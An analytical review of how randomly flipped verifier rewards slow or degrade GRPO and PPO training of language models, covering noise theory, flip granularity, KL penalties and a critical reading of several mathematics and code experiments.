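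b falls towards zero when J is positive and rises towards one when J is negative. When J is zero, b does not change on average, but it still wanders during a run because each group is a small sample. Rad and colleagues compare this wandering to genetic drift in a small population. The drift shrinks with the square root of the group size, and flips change its size only moderately, so as J approaches zero it increasingly hides whatever learning remains. If b is exactly 1, it stays there at any flip rate, because the model never produces a correct answer for training to reinforce.

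Most prompts have several correct solutions and many wrong ones. The full model multiplies the speed by a factor of at most 2, which depends on how concentrated the probability is within each set. When J is above zero, training gradually moves nearly all the probability to the correct solution that started out most likely, while the probability left on wrong solutions spreads evenly among them.

Rad and colleagues conclude from this model that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of learning. As long as J is positive, b still goes to zero when rewards are flipped, but more slowly. If time is measured by an internal clock that runs at a speed proportional to |J|·b(1 − b)/σ, the clean and flipped runs pass through exactly the same accuracies and mixtures of solutions, in the same order.

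### The slowdown grows as accuracy improves

However, the slowdown varies with b. At b = 0.5, the standard deviation σ is 0.5 at any flip rate p, so the flipped run moves at exactly 1 − 2p times the clean speed. At other values of b, flips raise σ above its clean value, which slows the run further.

The difference is greatest when the model has nearly mastered a prompt. With clean rewards σ shrinks along with b, so standardisation keeps magnifying the few remaining errors. The equation becomes db/dt = −η·b^(3/2), and late in training

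b ≈ 4/(η²t²)

With flips, correct answers still lose their reward with probability p, so σ never falls below √(p(1 − p)). The equation becomes db/dt = −η(1 − 2p)·b²/√(p(1 − p)), which gives

b ≈ √(p(1 − p)) / [η(1 − 2p)t]

Late in clean training, cutting the error rate to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as many steps as the run has already had, compared with ten times as many with flipped rewards. Uniformly stretching the time axis of the clean error curve therefore cannot reproduce the error curve for training with flipped rewards.

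Integrating the equation from b = 0.5 gives the number of steps to a target accuracy, as a multiple of the clean number:

| Flip rate | 1/(1 − 2p) | From 50% to 90% accuracy | From 50% to 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 6.2 | 13.5 |

The rule of thumb 1/(1 − 2p) is reasonably accurate up to 90% accuracy but far too low beyond it. Under symmetric flipping, b and 1 − b are interchangeable in the equation, so accuracy takes as long to rise from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%.

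This change of shape depends on dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ. If training only subtracts the group mean, as in Dr. GRPO, σ disappears from the equation, J becomes a plain multiplier, and flips stretch the curve by a factor of exactly 1/(1 − 2p). Rad and colleagues' project page gives a simplified GRPO equation, −ηJ·[b(1 − b)]^(3/2), in which J is also a plain multiplier. This equation keeps σ at its clean value. That is correct when a flip inverts a whole group, because the group's standard deviation stays the same, but wrong when responses flip one by one. The page also describes the decline of b as exponential, but both equations give a slower, power-law decline.

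The paper's equation 9 is also wrong. It makes the speed of noisy training relative to clean training proportional to 1/J, which would mean that flips accelerate learning. Directly below it, Rad and colleagues explain that the noisy run needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5, so the ratio should be proportional to J. Their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) repeats that noise primarily rescales convergence time but gives no formula for the ratio.

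The tails also depend on which kind of error the checker makes. Near full accuracy almost every response is correct, so only false negatives add variance. If the checker makes only false positives, b still falls as 1/t². Rad and colleagues cite these tails to explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives in their runs, but the tails imply that false negatives should do more harm. The effect of standardisation on hard prompts is a better explanation. The runs began at about 13% accuracy. At that accuracy, with J at 0.3, the update is 2.3 times as large when the checker makes only false negatives as when it makes only false positives.

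### A KL penalty lowers the end point

With a KL penalty, the flipped and clean runs no longer end in the same place. Rad and colleagues add a term that pulls the log-odds back towards those of the reference model, whose wrong-answer probability is b₀. Training comes to rest at a value b* where the pull of the penalty matches the push of the reward:

β·[L(b₀) − L(b*)] = η·(J/σ)·b*(1 − b*)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, L(b) = log(b/(1 − b)), and the factor for multiple solutions is set to 1. A smaller J weakens the push and leaves b* closer to b₀. If the reference model is right half the time and β is 0.04 times η, the equation gives a final accuracy of 97.7% with clean rewards, 92.3% at p = 0.2 and 81.8% at p = 0.4, and more training would not close these gaps.

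These losses are far larger than those implied by the earlier formula of El Mansouri and colleagues, which puts accuracy at practically 100% for a penalty weight of 0.04. The two models differ because Rad and colleagues multiply the reward term by b(1 − b) twice and the penalty term only once. They derive the penalty term from a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters. In GRPO, the penalty is usually part of the loss, so its gradient is taken with respect to the same parameters as the reward gradient and should also be multiplied by b(1 − b) twice. The factors then cancel, which gives the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues. In both models, flips lower the end point under a penalty, but the loss at the usual penalty weights is probably much smaller than the 5 points in the example.

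The penalty also limits the damage when J is negative. On their project page, Rad and colleagues call this a rescue of learning, but the resting point then lies between b₀ and 1, so the model still ends up worse than it started.

### What to expect from a run of fixed length

Experimenters usually train for a set number of steps, so a slower run shows up as a less accurate model. How much less depends heavily on where the run stops. Consider a prompt that the model initially solves 10% of the time, no KL penalty, and a run just long enough for clean rewards to bring it to 90%. The equation of Rad and colleagues then predicts these final accuracies, shown next to those for a run ten times as long:

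| Flip rate | Short run | Run ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 99.2% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 98.6% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

At a flip rate of 20%, the short run loses 38 points and the long run loses less than one. The theory therefore predicts that losses begin at a low flip rate when training is short or the prompts are hard, and at a higher one when clean training would have levelled off long before the end. The breakdown point should stay close to 50% in either case, although in a short run the gain at a 40% flip rate may be too small to detect.

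A test set averages over many such prompts. Training adds little on prompts the starting model already solves, and nothing at any flip rate on those it never solves. Most of the loss should come from prompts that a model trained on clean rewards learns to solve only shortly before the run ends. Flips also weaken the signal relative to the noise, which should make repeated runs differ more from one another. Experimenters would then need more random seeds to measure a loss of a given size.

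The percentages are rough because the model treats each prompt as a separate problem, while a real network shares parameters across prompts and has to generalise to new ones. The model also assumes small steps and ignores Adam, which can offset part of the slowdown.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies. An experiment can distinguish slower learning from lower final accuracy only if training with flipped rewards continues until the learning curve flattens. Rad and colleagues stopped their runs after 1,410 steps and say they are agnostic about where the curves would have ended.

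## Flipping one test, one response or a whole group

A flip rate of 10% means that each verdict has a one-in-ten chance of being reversed, but it doesn't determine which verdicts flip together. An experimenter can make a separate random draw for each response or one draw for the whole group, and can draw again each time a prompt comes up or keep the same result for the entire run. These choices don't change the average reward, but the trained models can differ by several points.

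### Four ways to apply the same flip rate

Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of randomly flipping test results on MBPP. The model writes 16 programs for each exercise, and each program is run on three tests, so the pass/fail results form a table with 16 rows and three columns. A program's reward is the share of tests it passes. The four methods differ in how much of the table a single random draw flips.

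| Version | What one draw inverts | Draws per group | Fully correct programs with a changed reward, p = 0.1 | All-correct groups with unequal rewards, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-test flips | One test result of one program | 48 | 27% | 99% |
| Response flips | All three results of one program | 16 | 10% | 81% |
| Shared-test flips | One test's results for all 16 programs | 3 | 27% | 0% |
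| Whole-group flips | All 48 results | 1 | 10% | 0% |

In every version, each test result flips with probability p, so the expected reward is still p + (1 − 2p)·r. The 27% in the table is the chance that at least one of three tests flips, 1 − 0.9³. Flipping tests individually therefore changes more rewards than flipping whole responses does, but usually by only a third of a point.

Shared-test flips are mild when each program passes either all three tests or none. If one test flips for the whole group, the correct programs drop to 2/3 and the failing ones rise to 1/3, but standardisation restores the gap to its full size, so the advantages are the same as in clean training. They reverse only if at least two of the three tests flip, which happens 2.8% of the time at p = 0.1. Partly correct programs weaken this protection. If the third test flips, a program that passed only the first two gets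 the full reward, while a fully correct program gets 2/3.

### One draw for the whole group

A whole-group flip changes every reward from r to 1 − r. The group mean changes from m to 1 − m, so each centred reward r − m becomes m − r, and the standard deviation stays the same. Let A be the list of the group's clean advantages, and let Z be 1 if the group flips and 0 otherwise. The advantages that reach the model are then

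A′ = (1 − 2Z)·A

which is A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p. Since Z has mean p and variance p(1 − p),

E[A′] = (1 − 2p)·A

Cov(A′) = 4p(1 − p)·AAᵀ

where AAᵀ is the matrix whose entry for responses i and j is AᵢAⱼ. (The derivation assumes that every response contains a code block, because the formatting penalty never flips.)

With whole-group flips, each group gives either the right update or its exact opposite, so the covariance matrix has noise only along A. These flips can't change how two correct responses compare with each other.

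Response flips are much less likely to reverse an update. In a group of 16 with eight correct responses, the incorrect responses earn more in total than the correct ones only if more than eight rewards flip. At p = 0.1 the chance of that is below one in 100,000, whereas whole-group flips reverse one update in ten. But response flips also give different rewards to equally good responses. When the standard deviation is computed over the group, as in the formula given earlier, the squared advantages of any group with unequal rewards add up to the group size. The two kinds of flip therefore add nearly the same total noise in an evenly split group, though response flips spread it over many directions rather than one.

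This should make whole-group flips the more damaging kind on evenly split groups. By the earlier calculation, it takes 96 responses with independent flips at p = 0.4, or six groups of 16, to establish the direction of the update on such a prompt. With whole-group flips, each group counts as a single observation, so the same rule requires 96 groups.

"Whole-group flipping at rate p" can describe two procedures. In an exploratory experiment, Plesner and colleagues made two draws per group, one for turning passes into failures and one for turning failures into passes. If only one of these flips occurs, every response gets the same reward and the group contributes no update. With both rates at 10%, the group's advantages are unchanged 81% of the time, reversed 1% of the time and zero 18% of the time. The expected advantages are still 0.8·A, as with a single draw at 10%, but the covariance is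 half as large.

### Groups in which every response is correct

When all 16 responses are correct, every advantage is zero with clean rewards. Flipping the whole group turns the 16 ones into 16 zeros, and the advantages are still zero.

If each response flips separately at p = 0.1, the chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. In the other 81% of groups, some correct responses earn a reward and others don't, so training sees a contrast that has nothing to do with correctness. The most common case is a single flip, which occurs in 33% of groups. The mean reward is then 15/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so the flipped response gets an advantage of

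(0 − 15/16) / (√15/16) = −√15 ≈ −3.9

and each of the others gets about +0.26. In an evenly split group with clean rewards, by comparison, the advantages are only +1 and −1. (The code that Plesner and colleagues recovered divides by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, so the figure there is −3.75.)

Each of the 16 responses is equally likely to flip, so these false contrasts favour none of them on average and the expected update is still zero. But each of these groups now adds as much squared advantage to the batch as a group with real information, and all of it is noise. The same happens on prompts the model never solves, where a single flipped response gets an advantage of +3.9 for a wrong answer.

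Standardisation causes much of the effect. Without it, the squared centred rewards of a group with one false failure add up to 0.94, compared with 4 for an evenly split group. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the added variance could help. Flips keep the standard deviation away from zero on very easy and very hard prompts, which reduces a penalty term in their guarantee that each update improves the model. They add that current methods don't benefit from this because those methods fix the regularisation strength in advance.

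Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Depending on the checker, 65% to 67% of the groups were unanimous, meaning all eight rewards were identical. If 65% of groups are unanimous and each reward flips independently with probability 0.1, the flips give about 37% of all groups differing rewards where they had identical ones. That is slightly more than the 35% whose rewards differed before the flips.

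Gupta and Joshi explain that some GRPO variants, such as DAPO, discard groups with identical rewards. Independent flips would make the rewards differ within most groups for prompts the model has mastered, so the filter would keep those groups. Xin estimates a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, so the errors of real checkers probably fall somewhere between independent and whole-group flips.

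The protection against whole-group flips comes from GRPO's group mean, and PPO's value network doesn't provide it. At p = 0.1, a value network that has learned the flipped rewards predicts 0.9 on a mastered prompt, so every response gets an advantage of +0.1 in an unflipped group and −0.9 in a flipped one.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained with PPO and flipped the rewards for all responses to a question together. They argue that flipping responses separately "does not effectively introduce noise" and can only slow convergence. This is plausible for groups split evenly between correct and incorrect responses, but it doesn't account for groups that are all correct or all incorrect, where separate flips can create false contrasts that GRPO amplifies.

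### Results at a 10% flip rate

Plesner and colleagues trained two models with each version at p = 0.10. The scores are the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, including any formatting penalties. "Best" is the highest score at any checkpoint, and "final" is the score at the last checkpoint. The table gives the mean where there was more than one run.

| Training reward | Qwen3 8B: runs | Best | Final | GLM4 9B: runs | Best | Final |
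|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 3 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| Whole-group flips | 6 | 0.891 | 0.883 | 3 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Shared-test flips | 2 | 0.893 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| Response flips | 2 | 0.864 | 0.863 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| Single-test flips | 2 | 0.854 | 0.852 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609, so every version kept most of the gain. In both models, the best scores under whole-group and shared-test flips were within 1.4 points of the clean baseline, while those under response and single-test flips were 3.0 to 4.6 points below it. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that tolerance depends on the granularity of the flips.

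The pattern matches the table of false contrasts, since unanimous groups stay unanimous in the two versions that lost little and usually don't in the two that lost more. Unanimous groups also become more common as a model improves. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 responses are correct in 85% of its groups, so false contrasts would interfere most when only a few problems still offer anything to learn.

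That explanation is untested, however. A direct test would be to flip responses separately but discard every group that was unanimous before the flips. If the false contrasts cause the loss, most of it should disappear. Plesner and colleagues say the algebra gives a reason to study the structure of errors but doesn't prove which structure trains a better model.

Each setting has only one to six runs, which limits what the comparisons can show. For Qwen3 8B, the best scores with response flips were 2.7 points lower than with whole-group flips. Assuming equal spread, comparing six runs with two gives a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 5.6 points for that difference, so this comparison alone is inconclusive. The evidence is clearer when settings are pooled. The best scores of the eight runs with whole-group or shared-test flips averaged 3.3 points higher than those of the four runs with response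 or single-test flips, with an interval of roughly 1.4 to 5.1. For final scores, the difference is 2.5 points and the interval is 0.2 to 4.8. These intervals are somewhat optimistic because the choice of which settings to pool was based on the results.

The GLM4 9B runs show the same pattern, but three of the four flipped settings were run only once, and the final scores under shared-test and single-test flips differ by only half a point. Response flips and single-test flips can't be ranked against each other, because their order differs between the two models. All the runs were also scored on the same 90 problems, each worth 1.1 points, so variation between runs doesn't measure how the results would change on other problems. Other training settings can matter more than the kind of flip. When Plesner and colleagues trained on clean rewards but excluded the least likely tokens during sampling,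 the best score fell by 7 points for Qwen3 8B and 9 for GLM4 9B.

Still, the results are strong enough to show that the flip rate at which Qwen3 8B starts to lose performance on MBPP depends on what is flipped. With whole-group flips, a strict reader would put that rate at 40%. With response or single-test flips, performance is clearly worse at 10%, the only rate in this comparison, so the decline could start at a lower rate.

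### Resampled and persistent flips

Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up. They trained on 374 problems for about 260 rounds of 48 problems each, so the model saw each problem about 33 times. With whole-group flips at p = 0.2, a problem's rewards are inverted six or seven of those times on average, and the chance that they are inverted more than half the time is about one in 18,000. At p = 0.4 that chance is 12%. Resampling therefore gives nearly every problem mostly correct feedback, except at high flip rates.

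With persistent flips at p = 0.2, one problem in five has inverted rewards on all 33 visits. More visits don't correct the error, and training consistently rewards the model for getting those problems wrong.

Whether the model still improves depends on what it learns from the other problems. Suppose the clean gradient of each problem is the sum of a shared part u, which improves the model on all problems, and a part specific to that problem. Averaged over the dataset, persistent flips leave

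(1 − p)·u − p·u = (1 − 2p)·u

of the shared part, the same as resampled flips. The specific parts differ. Resampled flips shrink all of them by 1 − 2p, while persistent flips leave them intact on the clean problems and reverse them on the inverted ones. New test problems benefit only from the shared part, so a model could in principle make progress on the test set while it gets worse at some of its training problems.

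The equality holds only at the start, because clean and inverted problems then develop differently. Suppose shared learning brings the model to the point where all 16 responses to an inverted problem are correct. The rewards are all 0, so the problem has no effect on training. If one response is later wrong, it alone gets a reward, and its advantage is +3.9. The same wrong answer would get −3.9 on a clean problem. Training therefore amplifies occasional mistakes on inverted problems instead of correcting them as it does on clean ones.

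Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a related error, wrong answer keys, in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems, half of which had incorrect keys. They measured accuracy by comparing the model's most frequent answer to each problem with the true answer. Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems. Later, it kept rising on the correctly labelled problems but lagged behind on the others.

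They attribute the early gains to shared parameters, and their theorem gives a condition for them. Let γ be the strength with which an update on a clean problem supports the right answer to a mislabelled one, relative to the mislabelled problem's own pull towards its wrong key. If the advantages on both kinds of problem are equally large, right answers to mislabelled problems gain ground as long as the share of mislabelled problems is below

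γ / (1 + γ)

The limit on p falls from 1/2 when γ = 1 to 1/3 when γ = 0.5. Persistent errors can therefore begin to dominate on the affected problems while p is still well below 0.5.

A wrong answer key rewards only one wrong answer, whereas an inverted reward favours all of them. If the model never produces the answer in the wrong key, every response earns 0 and the problem has no effect. An inverted reward has an effect whenever the model's responses are a mixture of right and wrong, so persistent inversion is probably more harmful than wrong keys at the same rate.

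Resampled and persistent flips differ only when training uses a problem more than once. Lv and colleagues plot 150 training steps, which cover at most 19,200 of their 57,000 problems, so their results would look the same under either scheme. The MBPP runs use each problem 33 times, so the choice matters there, and the tolerance that Plesner and colleagues measured applies only to resampled flips.

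## Mathematics experiments

Random flipping has lowered scores by very different amounts in different mathematics experiments. Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of their training questions, and their model's best score fell by less than 4 points. El Mansouri and colleagues injected slightly fewer errors while training a different model, which lost 27 points. The experiments differ in almost every setting, and some of those differences could explain part of the gap.

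### Flipping 40% of the questions

Lv and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. The check extracts the model's boxed answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. They used PPO without a KL penalty, with 128 questions per step and four responses to each. They tested flip rates from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points, and a flip inverted the rewards of all four responses to a question. As noted earlier, their results would look the same whether flips were resampled or persistent.

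Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that the model started at 4.82% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Its best score was 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. At flip rates of 10% to 30%, final accuracy was comparable to the clean baseline and the model improved about as quickly. At 50%, training failed. Lv and colleagues call this a collapse, while Gupta and Joshi interpret it as a failure to learn, which the theory predicts when J is zero. Because the model started near 5%, its score had little room to fall, so a collapse is hard to distinguish from a failure to learn.

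The results on two other tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), followed a similar pattern but fluctuated more. On both, the best score with 20% flips was higher than with clean rewards, which is more likely chance than a benefit of flipping.

Chance also makes it uncertain how much flipping it takes before accuracy on MATH-500 starts to fall. With 500 problems, a score near 74% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 3.8-point loss with 40% of rewards flipped is not much larger than the measurement error. Comparing two models on the same problems is somewhat more precise than this suggests. The scores also come from the best checkpoint in each run, which hides any later decline.

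### Answer format or reasoning?

The untrained model's score of 4.82% is probably far below what it could do, so the rise to 72.02% makes 40% flips look less harmful than they may be. A correct answer scores zero if the model doesn't box it. Cai and colleagues measured 47.5% on the same test for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a much smaller relative with extra mathematical training, and 52.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version. If Qwen2.5-7B could already solve about half of the problems, then about 45 of the 71 points gained in clean training came from learning to write out solutions and present answers that the check could read. This estimate is rough because the specialised models are probably better at mathematics.

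Another experiment by Lv and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They picked 40 phrases common in the outputs of the model trained on clean rewards, such as "We know that". They then trained a new model with a reward of 0.025 for each such phrase, up to a total of 1, and a penalty for repetition, without checking whether the answer was correct.

| Training reward | Best score on MATH-500 | Share of the clean gain |
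|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.82% | 0% |
| Key phrases only | 70.21% | 92% |
| Correctness, 40% of questions flipped | 72.02% | 95% |
| Correctness, clean | 75.85% | 100% |

At its peak, the model trained on phrases achieved 92% of the clean gain without any information about correctness. This gain reflects more than formatting, since the phrases encourage the model to reason step by step, which can help it find the right answer. The model later got worse because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it hit the length limit without giving an answer.

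Flipping 40% of the rewards looks much more harmful when the results are compared with the phrase-only run. Clean correctness rewards beat that run by 5.6 points, but rewards with 40% flips beat it by only 1.8, so flipping removed about two thirds of the advantage of checking answers. The exact fraction is very uncertain because these differences are small.

Models can also learn a format from very noisy rewards, because the format is the same for every question. Suppose each of the 128 questions in a batch pushes the model equally hard towards boxing its answers, or away from it if the question's reward is flipped. At a 40% flip rate, the flipped questions outnumber the others in only about 1% of batches. At 50%, each batch is equally likely to push the model either way. This would explain why the model still learned at 40% but learned nothing at 50%.

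Lv and colleagues argue instead that responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. But the model didn't learn at a 50% flip rate, where training rewards an even larger share of the wrong answers. Going from 40% to 50% removes the remaining preference for correct answers, so much of the learning must have depended on that preference. The phrase experiment supports a weaker version of their claim, that much of the improvement comes from how the model writes its solutions.

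### Models that tolerate less

Qwen2.5-3B tolerated flipped rewards about as well as the 7-billion-parameter model, but Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant. Llama scored lower even with clean rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at a flip rate of 30%. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than failure. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning.

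The mechanism could be noise from questions that the model always gets wrong. At p = 0.3, a PPO value network that has learned the flipped rewards predicts 0.3 for such a question. If the question's rewards are flipped, all four wrong answers get an advantage of +0.7, and otherwise they all get −0.3. These advantages average to zero, but a model that fails most questions receives mostly this noise, and without a KL penalty nothing keeps it close to its starting point. Qwen2.5-7B also started with very few correct answers, but it may have avoided the problem by quickly learning to give readable answers. Nobody has tested this explanation.

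Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions, using reward models that were right 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. In GPT-4o's comparison of the results on 200 questions, training with the 85% reward model beat training with the 75% one by a net 4 points. The 65% reward model produced a clearly worse model, although its error rate of 35% is below the 40% that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated in mathematics. The two experiments differ in their tasks and scoring, and a reward model's errors aren't random in the way injected flips are.

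### Flipping single responses

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random, separately for each response. They trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and three larger ones on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Most runs used Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO without standardisation, with five responses per prompt.

None of these experiments uses symmetric error rates. In the Dr. GRPO runs, the false negative rate is always 10 percentage points above the false positive rate (for example, 20% and 10%). The expected mean-centred gradient depends only on J, so each pair of error rates can be matched to a symmetric flip rate equal to their average, which gives the same J. The table gives the clean score and the points lost at each matched flip rate.

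| Model and dataset | Clean score | 10% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 5.6 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | – | 9.2 | – | 14.7 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | – | 1.8 | – | 0.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | – | 12.8 | – | 27.4 | – |

These losses are hard to reconcile with Lv and colleagues' claim that flipping responses separately has minimal impact on final performance. They also don't fit the idea that Qwen models are robust and Llama models fragile. On MATH, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, while the larger Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its score at a 35% flip rate. Llama-3.2-3B may have lost so little because clean training had added little to its score. The paper doesn't give the untrained models' scores, so this explanation can't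 be checked and the breakdown points are unknown.

### Why the losses could be so large

Each run lasted ten epochs, or passes through the training problems. In theory, flips slow Dr. GRPO by a factor of exactly 1/J, so ten epochs at J = 0.3 should take a model about as far as three clean epochs, and ten at J = 0.1 only as far as one. If the clean model was still improving after that point, the flipped run would finish with a lower score even if it would eventually reach the same score with more training. El Mansouri and colleagues evaluated their models every five epochs but report only the final scores. The intermediate scores would allow a direct test, since the clean score at epoch five should match the final score at J = 0.5.

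Their runs also had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. At J = 0.1, this penalty acts as if it were ten times as strong. Gupta and Joshi suggest that longer training might therefore not close the gap. However, in the idealised model of El Mansouri and colleagues, Dr. GRPO with this penalty would still multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000 at J = 0.1. The point where training settles is therefore unlikely to explain losses of 26 to 31 points.

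The missing ratio clipping is a more plausible cause. The training objective uses the probability ratio of the whole response, which is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If an update makes each of 300 tokens 1% more likely, the ratio for the response rises to about 20. Without clipping, the response's gradient is multiplied by that ratio, so a wrong answer that was rewarded by mistake can have increasing weight in later updates from the same batch. Limiting the overall size of the gradient offers some protection but doesn't correct the relative weights of the responses.

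El Mansouri and colleagues tested clipping in 50-step runs with Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K. The table shows the model's accuracy without correction for the errors.

| Ratio clipping | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 47.0% | 41.8% |
| PPO limits (0.8 to 1.2) | 57.0% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| DAPO limits (0.8 to 1.28) | 57.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Tight limits (0.9 to 1.15) | 50.3% | 43.6% | 34.4% |

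Restoring ordinary clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points. Gupta and Joshi take this as a sign that part of the loss in the main runs may come from the setup. But the gain is nearly the same at every error level. As the error level rose from 15% to 35%, accuracy fell by 9.5 points without clipping, 8.4 with the PPO limits and 9.7 with the DAPO limits. If clipping mainly protected the model from flipped rewards, it should have helped more when there were more of them. Clipping may instead improve training in general, in which case the clean run would also have gained about 6 points and the loss from flipping would be unchanged. The ablation did not include a clean run, which would be needed to test this.

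These short runs also suggest that flips did more than slow training down. At a matching rate of 15%, where J is 0.7, the unclipped model reached 51.3% after 50 steps. If flips only slowed training, the model at 35%, where J is 0.3, should have reached the same accuracy after about 117 steps, which is one epoch if each step covers the paper's batch size of 64 problems. The model at 35% had reached only 50.2% after ten epochs. But a step may cover several batches, which would make the shortfall smaller.

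Accumulated noise could explain such a shortfall. With a false negative rate of 40%, 91% of groups of five correct responses receive unequal rewards. Omitting standardisation helps less in small groups than in large ones. When one response in an all-correct group of five is wrongly marked as a failure, the squared centred rewards sum to 0.8, compared with 1.2 in the most evenly split group. At a constant learning rate, the resulting random updates could keep the model fluctuating at a lower accuracy, and further training wouldn't remove them.

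### What correcting the rewards achieved

El Mansouri and colleagues repeated every run with a correction based on the known error rates. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies the centred rewards by 1/J. It raised the score in all sixteen full-length Dr. GRPO comparisons with injected errors. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, the gain grew from 0.7 points at a matching rate of 10% to 8.0 points at 45%, where the corrected model still finished 18 points below the clean baseline. The correction also magnifies the noise, which may explain much of the remaining loss.

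Llama-3.2-1B gained far more. Its corrected scores at flip rates of 10%, 15% and 25% were 70.6%, 71.0% and 68.5%, all above the clean baseline of 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser, which helps the model generalise. Alternatively, the clean run may have been poorly tuned. Their optimiser, AdamW, mostly cancels a constant multiplier, so the correction's main lasting effect should be to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. A clean run with its rewards multiplied by 1.43, as in the corrected run at 15%, might have done just as well. Without that control, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from repairing the damage done by flipped rewards.

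In the standardised version of GRPO, the basic correction should have no effect, so the GRPO runs are a useful check on how much scores vary by chance. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.7% without the correction and 75.4% with it. In two further comparisons that used reward models' verdicts, the basic correction raised the score by 0.8 points in one and lowered it by 3.7 in the other. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude from such drops that the correction also needs an adjustment for the variance. But by their own algebra the uncorrected and basic versions are equivalent, so the differences probably reflect chance or some other change in the setup. Every configuration used one fixed seed, and if chance alone can move a score by 3.7 points, single runs can't establish smaller gains or losses.

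With the variance adjustment, the run with injected errors rose to 77.9%, close to its clean baseline of 78.4%. The adjustment changes training because it replaces the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would be without the noise.

They also trained on reward models' verdicts without injecting any errors. To estimate the error rates, they changed numbers in correct solutions and counted how often the reward models misjudged a solution. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.59. A second reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had a J of 0.46. Yet with uncorrected Dr. GRPO training, Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% using the second reward model and 52.5% using AceMath. The estimated error rates may not apply to the mistakes that the trained model makes, or the reward models' errors may follow patterns that J doesn't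 capture. Correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's scores to 68.5% with the second reward model and 59.2% with AceMath, and it raised Qwen3-0.6B's scores by about 2.3 points with either.

The code experiment used APPS, a set of competitive programming problems, and a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones, so J was about 0.24. Correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.6% to 8.7%. On 3,765 test problems, the second difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. No run used real unit tests as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reward model's errors lowered accuracy.

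### Injected errors in larger training runs

Cai and colleagues also injected errors into the rewards of individual responses, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. None of their injected-error runs used equal rates, but the matching symmetric flip rate is 15%. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for one epoch on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. The runs used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a KL weight of only 0.001.

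Accuracy on each of the six mathematics tests is an average over 16 samples per problem. Uncorrected errors lowered accuracy substantially in all three models, and both corrections recovered most of the loss. The results are plotted without exact numbers. All the runs with errors used a 15% error rate, so they don't show the rate at which accuracy begins to fall.

It is also unclear what the corrected runs changed. Version 2 of the paper describes a different implementation from the one discussed earlier. It applies ordinary standardisation after the backward correction, which should make the corrected and uncorrected runs identical. Its forward correction multiplies each standardised advantage by a weight that is negative for rejected responses. Those responses also have negative advantages, so the product is positive and training would make them more likely. The code presumably differs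 from this description, since the reported scores improved.

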